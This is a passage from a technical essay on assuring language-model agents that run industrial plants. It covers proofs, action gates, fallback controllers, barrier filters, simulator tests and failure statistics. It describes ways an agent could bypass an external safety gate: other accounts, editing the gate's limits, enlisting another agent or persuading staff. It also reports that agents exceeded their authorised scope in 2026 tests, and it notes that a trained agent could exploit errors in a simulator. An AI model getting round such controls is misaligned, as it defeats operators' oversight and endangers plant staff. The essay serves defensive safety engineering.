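Regulation limits that freedom. HSE applies the ALARP principle separately to risks on the site and risks beyond the fence, and it assesses the operator's case instead of accepting the operator's chosen number. Ammann asks how the people affected can have an informed and legitimate say in what risk is acceptable, especially when they disagree. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funded six teams from fields including law, economics and philosophy to work on how specifications can reflect social values. For a single column, the operator should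 at least write down the tolerable frequency, the baseline and the margin before the trial starts, and the supplier should have no say in any of them.

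## Mathematical proof and limits enforced outside the agent

Once a specification has numbers, an operator can ask for a mathematical proof as well as test results. A proof is stronger evidence than a good test result because it covers every situation that fits its assumptions, not only those that somebody tried. For an AI agent, the hard questions are which part of the system anyone can prove things about and whether the assumptions hold at the plant.

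### What a proof needs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components, which ARIA's programme also adopted. A plant model (the paper's "world model") predicts what each action will do. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the agent meets the specification according to the model, and produces a certificate that others can check. For the distillation column, the model would predict pressure from the steam flow and the cooling water, the specification would require pressure to stay below 2.0 bar, and the verifier would try to show that the modelled pressure stays below that limit for every permitted sequence of steam setpoints.

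Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by strength from 0 to 10, with improvised testing at level 1, a mathematically sound upper limit on the probability of failure at level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read at level 10. They count only the top three levels as strong guarantees, and concede that these take highly specialised labour even for simple properties of ordinary software. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A program of a few hundred lines can do it, so an operator could accept a proof from a supplier it does not trust.

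Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a small example of a proof about a physical system. A car approaches a stop sign, and its software chooses at short intervals whether to brake or accelerate. It may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

Here m − x is the distance to the sign, v is the speed, A is the acceleration, b is the deceleration under braking, and ε is the time until the next choice. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, A is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 metres per second squared, and ε is half a second. The rule then permits acceleration only if the sign is at least 20.4 metres away. In the worst case, the car travels 5.25 metres while speeding up to 11 metres per second, then needs 15.1 metres to stop, for a total of 20.4. Since the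 car can still stop before the sign after any permitted choice, the same reasoning applies to the next choice, and the proof covers any number of choices.

This proof does not depend on how the software chooses, so a trained agent could drive the car as long as other software offers it only the actions the rule permits. Researchers call this shielding.

Even a valid proof can be about the wrong requirement. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from an international conference on AI safety, distinguishes verification (the system meets its specification) from validation (the specification and the system meet people's needs). For example, a proof that the steam setpoint never exceeds 11 tonnes an hour remains valid on a hot afternoon when the condenser can handle only 10.5.

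### Why engineers verify the check instead of the agent

No one can currently prove properties of an entire large language model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to both the size of the models and the lack of specifications. There are about 10¹⁴³¹ possible texts of 1,000 characters using only 26 letters and spaces, and a proof would have to cover the model's response to all of them. It would also need a specification of a correct response, and no one has a formula for a correct response to a maintenance log.

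Even a proof about the model would not cover the service through which the plant runs it. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, put a language model in charge of a simulated distillation column and found that the hosting company's software ignored the setting that turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning. The model's weights were as published, but it ran in a different mode from the one requested.

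Small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning are easier to analyse, and researchers can train some of them together with a shield or a mathematical certificate. These methods still require either an accurate model of the safety-relevant parts of the environment or full knowledge of its dynamics, or they fail to scale to large problems, according to *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026).

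Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend building assurance around the AI model, at the boundary where its outputs meet the rest of the system. Some useful properties are easy to prove there. For example, an engineer needs only the check's code to prove that the agent's setpoint never leaves the range from 8 to 11 tonnes an hour. If setpoints move in steps of 0.1, there are 31 permitted values and 961 combinations of old and new setpoint, so a computer can try them all. Proving that the pressure never exceeds 2.0 bar also requires a plant model, because pressure depends on how the plant responds to the agent's commands.

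### The action gate

An action gate is a check outside the agent that accepts or refuses each command before it reaches the plant. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes one for language-model agents that adjust a real air-handling plant in South Korea, which supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Every command goes through the same code, which applies its checks in a fixed order. The table shows what those checks might be for the column. A tag is a named point in the control system, such as a setpoint.

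| Check | Example rule at the column | Example of a refused command |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tag | Steam setpoint only | Change the cooling-water flow |
| Range | 8 to 11 tonnes an hour, and no more than the condenser can handle | 12 tonnes an hour |
| Recent action by a person | No agent commands for 30 minutes after staff change the steam | Restore the steam that staff have just cut |
| Step size | At most 0.3 up | Go from 9 to 10 |
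| Hourly and cumulative change | At most 0.6 up in an hour, and 1.0 above the setpoint that staff last approved | A third increase of 0.3 within an hour |
| Waiting time | 15 minutes between increases | A second increase after 5 minutes |

After a command passes, the gate writes the value, reads it back from the control system and records the result. The read-back reveals commands that passed every check but never took effect. The cumulative limit makes the agent stop at 9 tonnes of steam an hour, whereas the ten small increases could otherwise take it from 8 to 11. In Joo and Kim's live runs, the gate refused 25 of 61 commands.

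The gate can be part of the plant's existing software. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), a language model operates a machine that coats mirrors, and the machine's own control software enforces the limits. The agent's commands pass through the same interlocks as those from the operator panel. Because the agent contains no safety logic, updating it does not change the limits.

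A gate like this does not model the process. The mirror machine's safety layer, for example, has no model of how the coating forms. The system in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026), in which agents run experiments on trapped ions, likewise guarantees only hardware limits, such as caps on radio-frequency power, and does not check whether an experiment is sensible. At the column, such a gate can stop a request for 12 tonnes an hour but cannot assess whether 10.5 is wise at that moment.

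### Handing over to a trusted controller

The Simplex arrangement, which dates from the 1990s, lets an unverified controller run the plant only while a simpler, trusted controller could still keep it safe. Zheng and colleagues use this arrangement as the last layer of their scheme, with the agent as the unverified controller. A monitor watches the plant and switches to the trusted controller if the plant approaches a state from which that controller might not be able to recover it. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the trusted controller, but not the agent.

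The switching point depends on how fast trouble develops. Suppose the column's pressure can rise by at most 0.05 bar a minute, the monitor checks it once a minute, and the trusted controller takes three minutes to stop a rise. The pressure could then rise by 0.2 bar in the four minutes after passing the switching point, so with a trip at 2.0 bar, the switch has to happen at 1.8 bar or below. The agent should get control back only at some lower pressure, such as 1.6 bar, or the two controllers could keep alternating. Switching to the trusted controller also allows an emergency cut within two minutes, which an agent that acts every 15 minutes cannot make.

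The column's existing control loop is the obvious choice of trusted controller, but it may be reliable only in the conditions for which engineers tuned it. The conventional controller in Rosenthal's simulation was tuned for one operating point, and its settings did not carry over to feed rates 20% higher or lower. If an agent moved the column that far, the existing controller might handle it badly after taking over. The agent therefore has to stay within the operating conditions that the trusted controller can handle.

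### The barrier-function filter

A barrier-function filter can alter a command instead of refusing it, so that the plant slows down as it nears a limit. Engineers first choose a function h that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a vessel with a limit of 10 bar (a rounder number than the column's limit), h can simply be 10 − p, where p is the pressure. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the condition for a controller that acts in steps:

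h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(present state), where 0 < γ ≤ 1

γ is the largest share of the remaining distance to the limit that the plant may use up in one step. At 9 bar, h is 1. If γ is 0.2, h must be at least 0.8 after the next step, so the pressure may rise to at most 9.2 bar. It may reach at most 9.36 bar after the second step and 9.89 bar after the tenth. If γ were 1, the filter would allow the pressure to reach 10 bar in one step.

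*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives a short proof. If each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − γ of h, then after k steps h is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value. This lower bound is never negative, so a vessel that starts below 10 bar never exceeds 10 bar.

To apply the condition, the filter needs a plant model that connects commands to pressures. Suppose each tonne an hour of steam above 9 tonnes an hour raises the pressure by 0.2 bar per step. At 9 bar the permitted rise is 0.2 bar, so the filter can allow at most 10 tonnes an hour. If the agent commands 11, the filter sends 10.

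In a real plant, the filter has to search at every step for the command closest to the agent's request among those that satisfy the condition. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), this search is generally nonconvex for controllers that act in steps, so a solver may miss the best answer or fail to find any in time. The pressure might also peak between two steps. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) addresses this by tightening the condition to allow for everything the plant could do before the next step.

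The condition also assumes that a suitable command always exists. If the cooling fails and even the minimum steam flow raises the pressure too quickly, no permitted setpoint will satisfy the condition, and only the safety system can help.

A faulty sensor can defeat the filter, as it can the column's formulas, even though the proof remains valid. If the pressure sensor reads 0.5 bar low, it shows 9.0 bar when the true pressure is 9.5. The filter then allows the reading to rise to 9.2, a true pressure of 9.7. As the reading rises towards the 10 bar limit over the following steps, the true pressure rises towards 10.5. Engineers can allow for this by lowering the limit to 9.5 bar, but only if they know the largest error the sensor can have.

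### What a gate adds to the column's budget

The column's frequency budget allowed the agent to cause at most 0.012 dangerous pressure rises a year, or one in about 2.8 million decisions. If a gate blocked some of the dangerous commands, the agent could make more mistakes and still stay within that budget. Clauses 9.3 and 9.4 of IEC 61511, which Kenexis discusses in a podcast, govern when ordinary control equipment may count as a protection layer. Ordinary control systems can be credited with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten, and the same limit applies to a gate built from ordinary control equipment.

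Like any other layer, the gate gets this credit only if it is independent of whatever starts the event and of the other layers. A check that runs inside the agent's software would get no credit. A gate on a separate controller that used the same pressure sensor as the agent would get no credit for hazards that begin with a bad reading from that sensor. If the operator counts the agent as part of the control system, the standard allows credit for only one further layer of ordinary control equipment, and that layer has to be independent of the first.

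| Gate | Dangerous commands the agent may issue each year | As a share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.012 | 1 in 2.8 million |
| Ordinary control equipment, fails 1 time in 10 | 0.12 | 1 in 280,000 |
| Safety function at the top of SIL 1, fails 1 time in 100 | 1.2 | 1 in 28,000 |
| The same safety function, but a tenth of dangerous commands lie within its limits | 0.11 | 1 in 310,000 |

The agent imagined earlier makes good decisions 99.9% of the time, and one in a hundred of its bad decisions is dangerous, so it issues a dangerous command once in 100,000 decisions. A SIL 1 gate would bring it within the budget, but an ordinary gate would not. At 1.2 demands a year, the SIL 1 gate would have to be rated on the hourly scale.

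The last row matters most because a gate built to the safety standard may almost never malfunction, but it still passes every harmful command its rules permit. If the rules permit a tenth of the dangerous commands, the more expensive gate protects about as well as an ordinary one without that gap. Better hardware cannot close the gap, and the operator would need evidence about which dangerous commands this agent tends to issue.

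### When the plant model is wrong

One objection to all such proofs is that a plant may be too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps will hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The column's agent makes 35,040 decisions a year, so if ε is one in a million, the property will hold for the whole year with a probability of at least about 96.6%.

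That is not good enough for the column, where ε would have to be no more than about one in 2.8 million to keep the chance of failure within 0.012 a year. With the proof, the model has to be validated instead of the agent, and comparing the model with plant data for 2.8 million steps would take about 80 years. The formula is pessimistic because many model errors do no harm, but using a less strict limit would require showing which errors are harmless.

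Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could reliably carry out complicated harmful plans only in a world predictable enough to model. This may be a fair point about very capable systems, but an agent needs no skill to send too much steam, so it could cause harm even in a plant too unpredictable to model. Their best reply is that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. For example, an operator who relies on a trial instead assumes that next year will resemble the trial.

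The effect of a model error depends on the design. The car's rule assumed a braking deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. On a wet road that allows only 2, a car that accelerates at 20.4 metres from the sign ends up 15 metres past it. The barrier filter degrades more gently. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) shows that the plant stays within a somewhat larger region if the model's error has a known bound. In the vessel example, if the pressure can end each step up to 0.1 bar above the prediction, it can overshoot the limit by at most 0.1 ÷ γ, which is 0.5 bar when γ is 0.2. A smaller γ makes the filter approach the limit more cautiously but correct an overshoot more slowly, so the possible overshoot is larger.

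Fulton and colleagues write that proofs about physical systems usually rely on assumptions about the state of the world, the decisions that everyone in it might make, and the effects of those decisions. For the column, these assumptions concern the true pressure, what control-room staff and other controllers may do, and how pressure responds to steam. They recommend checking these assumptions continually during operation. A gate could compare each predicted pressure with the measured one and suspend the agent when the difference exceeds the margin in the proof. This check would detect a condenser that fouls over several weeks, but it could detect a sudden loss of cooling too late.

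### Harm from permitted actions

Rosenthal tested a more ambitious gate than Joo and Kim's and found that individually harmless steps could still together cause harm. The test used a simulated column with 40 stages and 82 state variables. Every five minutes, a language model proposes purity targets for the top and bottom products. The gate runs a copy of the simulation 30 minutes ahead from its current state under the proposed targets, then checks the result against nine constraints on purity, liquid levels, flows and equipment. If the forecast breaks any of them, the gate blocks the proposal and keeps the last accepted targets.

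After a 20% rise in the feed, the ungated agent treated the disturbed purity as its new target in six of ten runs at one operating point and followed the plant further and further from specification. The gate accepted the early steps of this drift because each 30-minute forecast satisfied all nine constraints. Blocking the later steps cut the control error in the worst runs from about 11.5 to 0.8 on Rosenthal's scale. But the last accepted target had already drifted, and the column did not return to its specification within the hour in any of the runs examined.

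The simplest remedy was an extra instruction, outside the gate, telling the model to hold the specified purity. It reduced the failures from six in ten to none in ten. This is weak evidence, since it covers a single model and a failure that the researcher had already found. A cumulative limit is a more general defence, provided it measures change from the setpoint that staff approved. If it measures from the last accepted value, the reference point shifts with each change it accepts.

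### Harm from refusing a needed action

Refusing a change can also do damage. Suppose the agent raises the steam at noon and the cooling water fails at 12:05. If the rules required a 15-minute wait before every change, the agent could not cut the steam until 12:15. The column's rules avoid this by restricting only increases. But a sudden cut can starve the next unit of feed, and in some processes neither an increase nor a cut is always safe.

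Rosenthal's results show how easily a reasonable limit can make a plant unworkable. The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, 534 of them because the intended purity of the top product, 99%, was also the upper limit. The ordinary controls tend to settle above their target by a few hundredths of a percentage point or less, so the forecast exceeded the limit even when the agent asked for exactly 99%. At one operating point, the gate refused the first proposal in all 50 runs, and every run ended there because there was no earlier target to fall back on.

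Still, 318 refusals were useful because they replaced a wrong target with the specified one. Another 221 changed nothing because they blocked the specified target and substituted the same one. The proposed remedy is to set targets inside the limits by a margin at least as large as the usual overshoot, but Rosenthal has not tested it. An operator would also want a safe default for the first decision.

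An operator also cannot count on the agent to learn from refusals and stop needing the gate. When Fulton and colleagues penalised an agent in a video game for attempting unsafe actions, its performance fell and it still did not learn to avoid unsafe states.

### Ways around the gate

A proof about the gate's code covers only the commands that pass through the gate. An agent may have another account that can write to the control system, or access to the computer where engineers edit the gate's limits. It could also ask another agent to change a setpoint, or persuade an employee to enter one by hand. In tests during 2026, AI agents exceeded their authorised scope, so an operator should not assume that an agent will send commands only through the gate.

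The agent should have no route to the equipment that avoids the external check. In the trapped-ion system, the agent never communicates with the hardware directly, and separate software must authorise each call. The mirror system also prevents its agent from altering or selecting the measurements that researchers use to judge its work, but nobody has yet tested that system's safety layer against deliberate attempts to break it. At the column, engineers could try to change the steam setpoint from every other computer and account on the network, including the agent's own, and confirm that each attempt fails.

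### Results on realistic plants

According to Fulton and colleagues, formally verified models of physical systems usually have 10 to 15 differential equations, enough to describe a car or a small drone. Systems more like a process plant have weaker guarantees.

| Work | System | What the check covers | Main assumption or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal | Simulated distillation column with 82 state variables | One 30-minute forecast against nine constraints | The gate's model is the same simulator that stands in for the plant |
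| Joo and Kim | Real air-handling plant with 42 tags | Commands to one permitted setpoint per run | The gate does not forecast the plant's response |
| *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* | Real mirror-coating machine | Machine limits and interlocks | No model of the coating process |
| *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* | Real trapped-ion apparatus | Hardware limits | No check that the experiment is sensible |

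None of these four works proves that the physical process stays safe. Rosenthal's gate comes closest because it predicts outcomes, but each forecast holds the feed at its current value, so it covers only one possible future. Because the forecast and the simulated plant use the same equations, the tests could not show what happens when the model is wrong. The simulated distillation column has nine constraints, but none concerns pressure.

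## Tests in simulated plants

Nobody can yet prove that a whole plant stays safe when an agent runs it, so operators also need to watch agents at work. They can do this without risk in a simulator, where testers can repeatedly cut off a distillation column's cooling water and start again each time the column ruptures. But many published tests stop before the agent's actions have any consequences, and the usefulness of the others depends on how closely the simulator resembles the plant.

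### Building the test

The plant model is the central part of the simulation. A model of the column needs equations for the heat that enters with the steam, the vapour that rises and the heat that leaves at the condenser. It also needs the existing control loops, because the agent will send its setpoints to them.

Testers then inject faults by changing the model or its signals during a run. For example, they can halve the condenser's capacity at minute 20 to imitate a partial loss of cooling, or subtract a slowly growing amount from the pressure reading to imitate a drifting sensor. When the sensor drifts, the agent receives only the false reading, but the testers can also see the true pressure, which nobody at a real plant with a single sensor could do.

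It helps to run each fault twice, once with the simulated interlock working and once without it. The first run shows whether the column trips, and the second shows how high the pressure would have gone if the interlock had failed.

In the simulation, the agent should be able to request the same readings and send the same commands as it will at the plant. An agent that sees only the pressure reading cannot discover that the pressure sensor is wrong. If it also sees the temperature of the boiling liquid, which rises with pressure, it might notice that the two readings disagree.

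Before the first run, the testers decide what counts as a failure. To get a baseline, they also test the current controller with the same faults, starting conditions and random disturbances as the agent.

### Finding the fault

The easiest tests to run use recorded data instead of a simulator, and the agent has to find what is wrong in the data. *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a group of language-model agents that choose, write and run programs for detecting anomalies. One of the eight datasets, SWaT, comes from a water-treatment test plant. The agents scored 0.84 on it, averaged over five runs, compared with 0.58 for a rival agent system. The score is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen abnormal record as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would score 0.5, and a score of 0.84 means that the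 program ranks about one pair in six the wrong way round.

A detector can get a high score of this kind and still be useless in a control room. The same system scored 0.93 on a dataset of emails with very few anomalies, but averaged across its possible settings, only about 1% of the records it flagged were abnormal. Serious plant faults are also rare, and at that rate a detector would raise about a hundred false alarms for each real fault it flagged.

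FactoryBench, a benchmark that Merzouki (2026) describes, goes beyond detection. It uses sensor data from two industrial robot arms and asks questions at four levels: the state of the machine, the effect of an intervention, what would have happened otherwise, and what to do. At the column, the equivalent questions might be:

- Is the pressure rising?
- What would another 0.3 tonnes of steam an hour do?
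- Would the column have tripped if staff had cut the steam five minutes earlier?
- What should the setpoint be now?

Even on the last question, the agent only has to give an answer. If it replies that it would cut the steam at minute 20, the recording still shows the pressures from a column where nobody cut it. The agent never has to deal with the results of its own decision, such as a cut that was too small or that left the next unit short of feed.

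RISE, a Swedish research institute, built a simulated sawmill in which AI agents monitored a timber kiln, diagnosed faults and could request actions within preset limits. In a test, a humidity sensor gradually began to give false readings. According to the Swedish trade publication Elektroniktidningen, none of the AI models identified the fault. The false readings led to damaged timber in the simulation, and no alarm went off.

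Slow drift is hard to notice because a control loop tends to mask it. Suppose a kiln's humidity sensor drifts until it reads ten percentage points too high. The control system lets out moist air until the reading is back on target. The screen then shows normal humidity while the air is far too dry, and the timber cracks because its surface dries much faster than its core. The only clues are indirect, such as vents that are further open than usual at that stage of drying. A control loop would mask the drift in the column's temperature sensor in the same way.

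Joakim Eriksson, who built the RISE simulator, argues that an agent's performance is limited by what its tools let it see, and the harm it can cause by what they let it do. RISE is working on labels that give an agent each sensor's measured quantity, location, unit and plausible values. A reading of 50 °C may be normal in a kiln but a sign of serious trouble in a cooling system, and the labels should prevent an agent from confusing the two. They would not by themselves expose a sensor that drifts from one plausible value to another. To detect that, the agent also has to know how the measurements depend on each other.

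The kiln result is a warning about a particular fault, but it can't support a comparison. Elektroniktidningen doesn't name the models or give the number of runs. It also reports no result for a conventional drift alarm or an experienced kiln operator, who might also have missed the fault. More detail may follow, since the test is part of OTTO, a project due to run until April 2029 with 11.82 million kronor of public money, according to Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*.

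### Acting on a known fault

Other simulations give the agent the diagnosis and test only its response. This makes the results easier to interpret but overstates how well the agent would handle faults on its own. If an agent identifies 70% of faults and recovers from 90% of those, it handles only 63% overall.

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on two simulated plants. One was a set of four mixing tanks with a main pump and a bypass pump, modelled on laboratory equipment in Hamburg. The other was a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket, where three conventional control loops held the temperature, the liquid level and the feed flow.

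When a fault occurs, monitoring software identifies it. One agent picks a route back to normal operation, and another turns that route into commands, such as starting a pump or lowering the feed setpoint. A simulation runs the commands with the fault present, and ordinary code checks the outcome against interlocks, operating limits and a maximum recovery time. If the plan fails, the agents receive the reasons and try again. After too many failures, a predetermined fallback takes over.

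The researchers tested two small, cheap OpenAI models on eight faults, running each model ten times on each fault. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten.

| Plant | Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing tanks | Pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing tanks | Weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing tanks | Clogging | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing tanks | Sensor fault | 10 | 6 |
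| Mixing tanks | Leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Fouled heat-transfer surface | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor | Weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

For the mixing tanks, Vyas and colleagues report totals of 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60, but the five faults account for only 50 runs per model. The other ten may be the fault-free runs that each model also completed.

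GPT-4o-mini never left out equipment that the recovery plan required, and its mistakes in operating the tanks were all extra commands. With the weakened pump, 71 of its 184 activations were wrong because it kept switching on the main pump even though the chosen plan bypassed it. With the sensor fault, the commands correctly followed the plan, but the plan was wrong because it used the bypass when the normal route still worked. An action gate could stop the first mistake by blocking any command outside the chosen plan. It would be less able to stop the second, because those commands were all part of the chosen plan.

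A run on the reactor took about 52 seconds on average with the better model. If the pressure in the column rose by 0.05 bar a minute, as it might, it would rise by about 0.04 bar during that delay, which would fit within the two-minute deadline for cutting the steam. Vyas and colleagues rule out the method for processes that need a response within milliseconds.

An earlier study by two of the same researchers, *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), compares language models with a PID controller, a comparison the fault tests lack. The task was to hold the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters while a fan cooled one of them. A PID controller, the standard type in industrial control loops, corrects according to how large an error is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing.

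| Controller | Average temperature error, real heaters | Average temperature error, simulated heaters |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 1.29 |
| Llama, two versions | not tested | 1.88 and 2.12 |

Even the best language model had an error 35% larger than PID's on the real heaters and almost three times as large in the simulation, so Vyas and Mercangöz are generous in describing the performance as similar to PID. The models also made elementary physical mistakes. One gave both heaters equal power and overheated the one that was already hotter. In another example, a model predicted a temperature over 30 seconds and ended more than three degrees too high, when the correct value rose by about half a degree.

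All these models are old by late 2026, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. An operator would still need to see a newer model tested against the controller it would replace.

### What an average score hides

GPT-4o-mini recovered from faults in 64 of its 80 runs (80%), but 15 of its 16 failures came from three of the eight faults. For an operator worried about overheating, the more relevant result is for the stuck cooling valve, where the model succeeded only four times in ten.

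The failures were also correlated within each run. With the cooling valve stuck, the model succeeded at the first attempt in four runs and failed every retry in the other six. If each retry had had an independent 40% chance of success, five in a row would have failed only about 8% of the time. The model evidently misunderstood the problem in a way that the error messages did not correct, so more retries would probably have made little difference. Vyas and colleagues likewise distinguish systematic errors, which feedback cannot repair, from passing ones.

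Averages also give equal weight to failures of very different severity. In the reactor tests, a run counted as a failure if the fallback took over, even though the plant might have kept running safely. A recovery can include an excursion. In Vyas and colleagues' fouling example, the reactor temperature passes its nominal safety threshold before the agent reduces the feed and brings the temperature back down. For the column, a more useful report would give the highest pressure and the number of trips under each fault, and how often the agent's actions led to a worse result than leaving the steam unchanged.

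Reports of these tests also commonly omit the variation between runs. Because language models' outputs vary, a single run of each fault shows little. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four. Yu and colleagues report only the averages of their five runs, and Vyas and Mercangöz give one error figure per controller. An operator can't tell from either paper how far below average the worst run was.

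A perfect score may also be less impressive if conventional software would have achieved it too. In another experiment, Vyas and Mercangöz gave models diagrams of up to 25 plant states and asked for a valid route from a faulty state to normal operation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found one within five retries, while a small Llama model did so for only 30% of the largest diagrams. A textbook search program always finds the shortest route. Similarly, neither results table for the fault tests shows how often the fallback alone would have kept the plant running.

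Measures of general ability are even less informative about harm. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It also reports a shorter horizon for 80% success. The tasks are mostly software work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

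This is useful for judging whether a model could, for example, write a long program unaided. But the stricter of the two measures still allows one failure in five, while the column's budget allows the agent one dangerous decision in about 2.8 million. Neither measure separates harmless failures, such as a program that does not run, from damaging ones. A longer horizon also does not mean that dangerous actions are rarer, since a model can complete its task and do something harmful along the way.

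### Whether the simulator behaves like the plant

Even a pair of desktop heaters proved hard to simulate accurately. PID's error was 3.6 times as large on the real heaters as in the simulation, and GPT-3.5's was 1.7 times as large. PID had the smaller error in both settings, but its relative advantage shrank on the real heaters. If an operator had set a non-inferiority margin of 50%, GPT-3.5 would have failed in the simulator and passed on the real equipment. Another simulator could as easily pass a controller that would fail on the real equipment.

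Part of the difference came from how the heaters behaved while the model worked out its next move. The simulated heaters paused for a fixed 30 seconds, but the real ones kept heating until the model responded, which took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. By then the readings no longer matched what the model expected, which led to more retries and longer delays. Vyas and Mercangöz had built the simulation because varying starting conditions, room conditions and delays made results from the real equipment inconsistent. The simulator made the experiment repeatable by removing some of the difficulties an agent would face at a plant.

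Engineers can check a simulator against the plant's records. For the column, they would use part of the records to estimate unknown values, such as how quickly the condenser removes heat, and then see how well the simulator predicts a part they had set aside.

A simulator that is accurate one minute ahead can be badly wrong 30 minutes ahead. Suppose it starts each minute from the measured pressure and predicts the next minute's pressure 0.01 bar too low, an error that would barely show on a chart. In a test of an agent, the simulator has to run without corrections from the real plant. If the errors simply add up, after 30 minutes it will show 1.7 bar when the real column would have reached its trip pressure of 2.0 bar.

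Ordinary records can also mislead engineers about cause and effect. If the present controls add steam whenever the feed increases, engineers may not be able to tell from the records alone how much each one affects the pressure. The simulator would then poorly predict what happens if an agent changed the steam but not the feed. To separate the effects, engineers have to move the steam setpoint deliberately, perhaps by 0.2 tonnes an hour, while the feed stays constant.

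A bigger problem is that plants rarely operate in the conditions that matter most. If dangerous pressure rises happen 0.1 times a year, ten years of records contain about one. So a simulator can match a decade of normal operation almost perfectly and still be wrong about what happens above 1.8 bar, where the condenser is overloaded and the emergency cut has to work.

Testers can allow for known uncertainty in the simulator. If its pressure may be wrong by up to 0.1 bar, a simulated peak of 1.95 bar doesn't show that the real column would stay below 2.0, so the pass mark has to be 1.9. They can also test the agent on several hundred versions of the column, with different condenser capacities, valve speeds and sensor delays, all consistent with the plant's records. If the agent trips only the versions with slow valves, the operator knows to measure the real valves' speed before going further.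 Varying the simulator is especially important for agents trained by reinforcement learning, because an agent that has learned to exploit an error in the simulator will also score well when tested in the same simulator.

Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a representative plant model. Where the model does not match the plant, or where sensors are noisy and equipment is worn, they recommend wider safety limits or continual recalibration, but their experiments tested neither. An outside check would also help, since the people who built a simulator share its assumptions. Narkilahti, Unga and colleagues describe in *Digital solutions for forestry* how the developers of a forestry-machine simulator invited a RISE researcher to contribute an independent view of validation and safety.

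### Faults that nobody modelled

A simulator can only produce events that its equations allow. If nobody has included foaming, the liquid in the simulated column will never foam and rise with the vapour, however many runs the testers make. Nor will the simulator reproduce a column's odd behaviour after heavy rain unless someone has asked the control-room staff about it and worked out why it happens. Running the same eight faults a million times would give very precise results for those faults, but would not show how the agent handles others.

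Software can generate more varied tests, but it also needs source material. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) generated 1,800 test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare and compared them with 125 regulatory requirements. Their best method covered 48.3% of the requirements. These rules were already written down, whereas some of a plant's hazards may not appear in any document.

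A check that runs before each action can also miss a danger if the fault behind it has not been modelled. Vyas and colleagues concede that their simulation can validate actions only against faults that engineers have modelled in advance. Suppose a column's condenser begins to fail, but the monitoring software does not recognise the fault and instead reports that a pressure sensor is reading too high. The agent plans to leave the steam flow unchanged. The simulation tests this plan on a column with a faulty sensor and a working condenser, where it appears safe, so the check approves it while the real pressure continues to rise.

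Testers can find out how an agent reacts to faults it was not prepared for. People independent of the supplier could choose some faults, keep them secret and give the agent no label for them. Often the right response would be to notice that the readings no longer fit any known explanation, stop raising the steam and hand over to control-room staff while they still have time to act. Tests should also include runs with no fault, because an agent that hands over at every small disturbance would pass the secret tests but be useless to the plant.

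## Statistical evidence from operating records

A real plant produces faults that nobody thought to put in a simulator, so operating records can reveal dangers that simulated tests miss. But the worst events are rare. The distillation column's present controls allow a dangerous pressure rise about once in ten years, so a trial of a few months will probably include none unless the agent causes them far more often.

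### What a clean record is worth

If dangerous events occur at random, at a constant rate of λ an hour, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). This falls to 5% when λt is about 3. After t hours without an event, an engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that

λ ≤ 3 ÷ t

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the same rule to surgeons. After 100 operations without a particular complication, its true risk could still be as high as 3%.

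To show that a failure happens at most once in 100,000 hours, an operator needs 300,000 failure-free hours, which is 34 years for one unit. The column's budget allows the agent one dangerous pressure rise in about 80 years, so showing that the agent stays within it would take about 240 years, or 8.4 million decisions, without a dangerous rise. If one occurred, the 3 in the formula would become 4.74 and the operator would need about 380 years.

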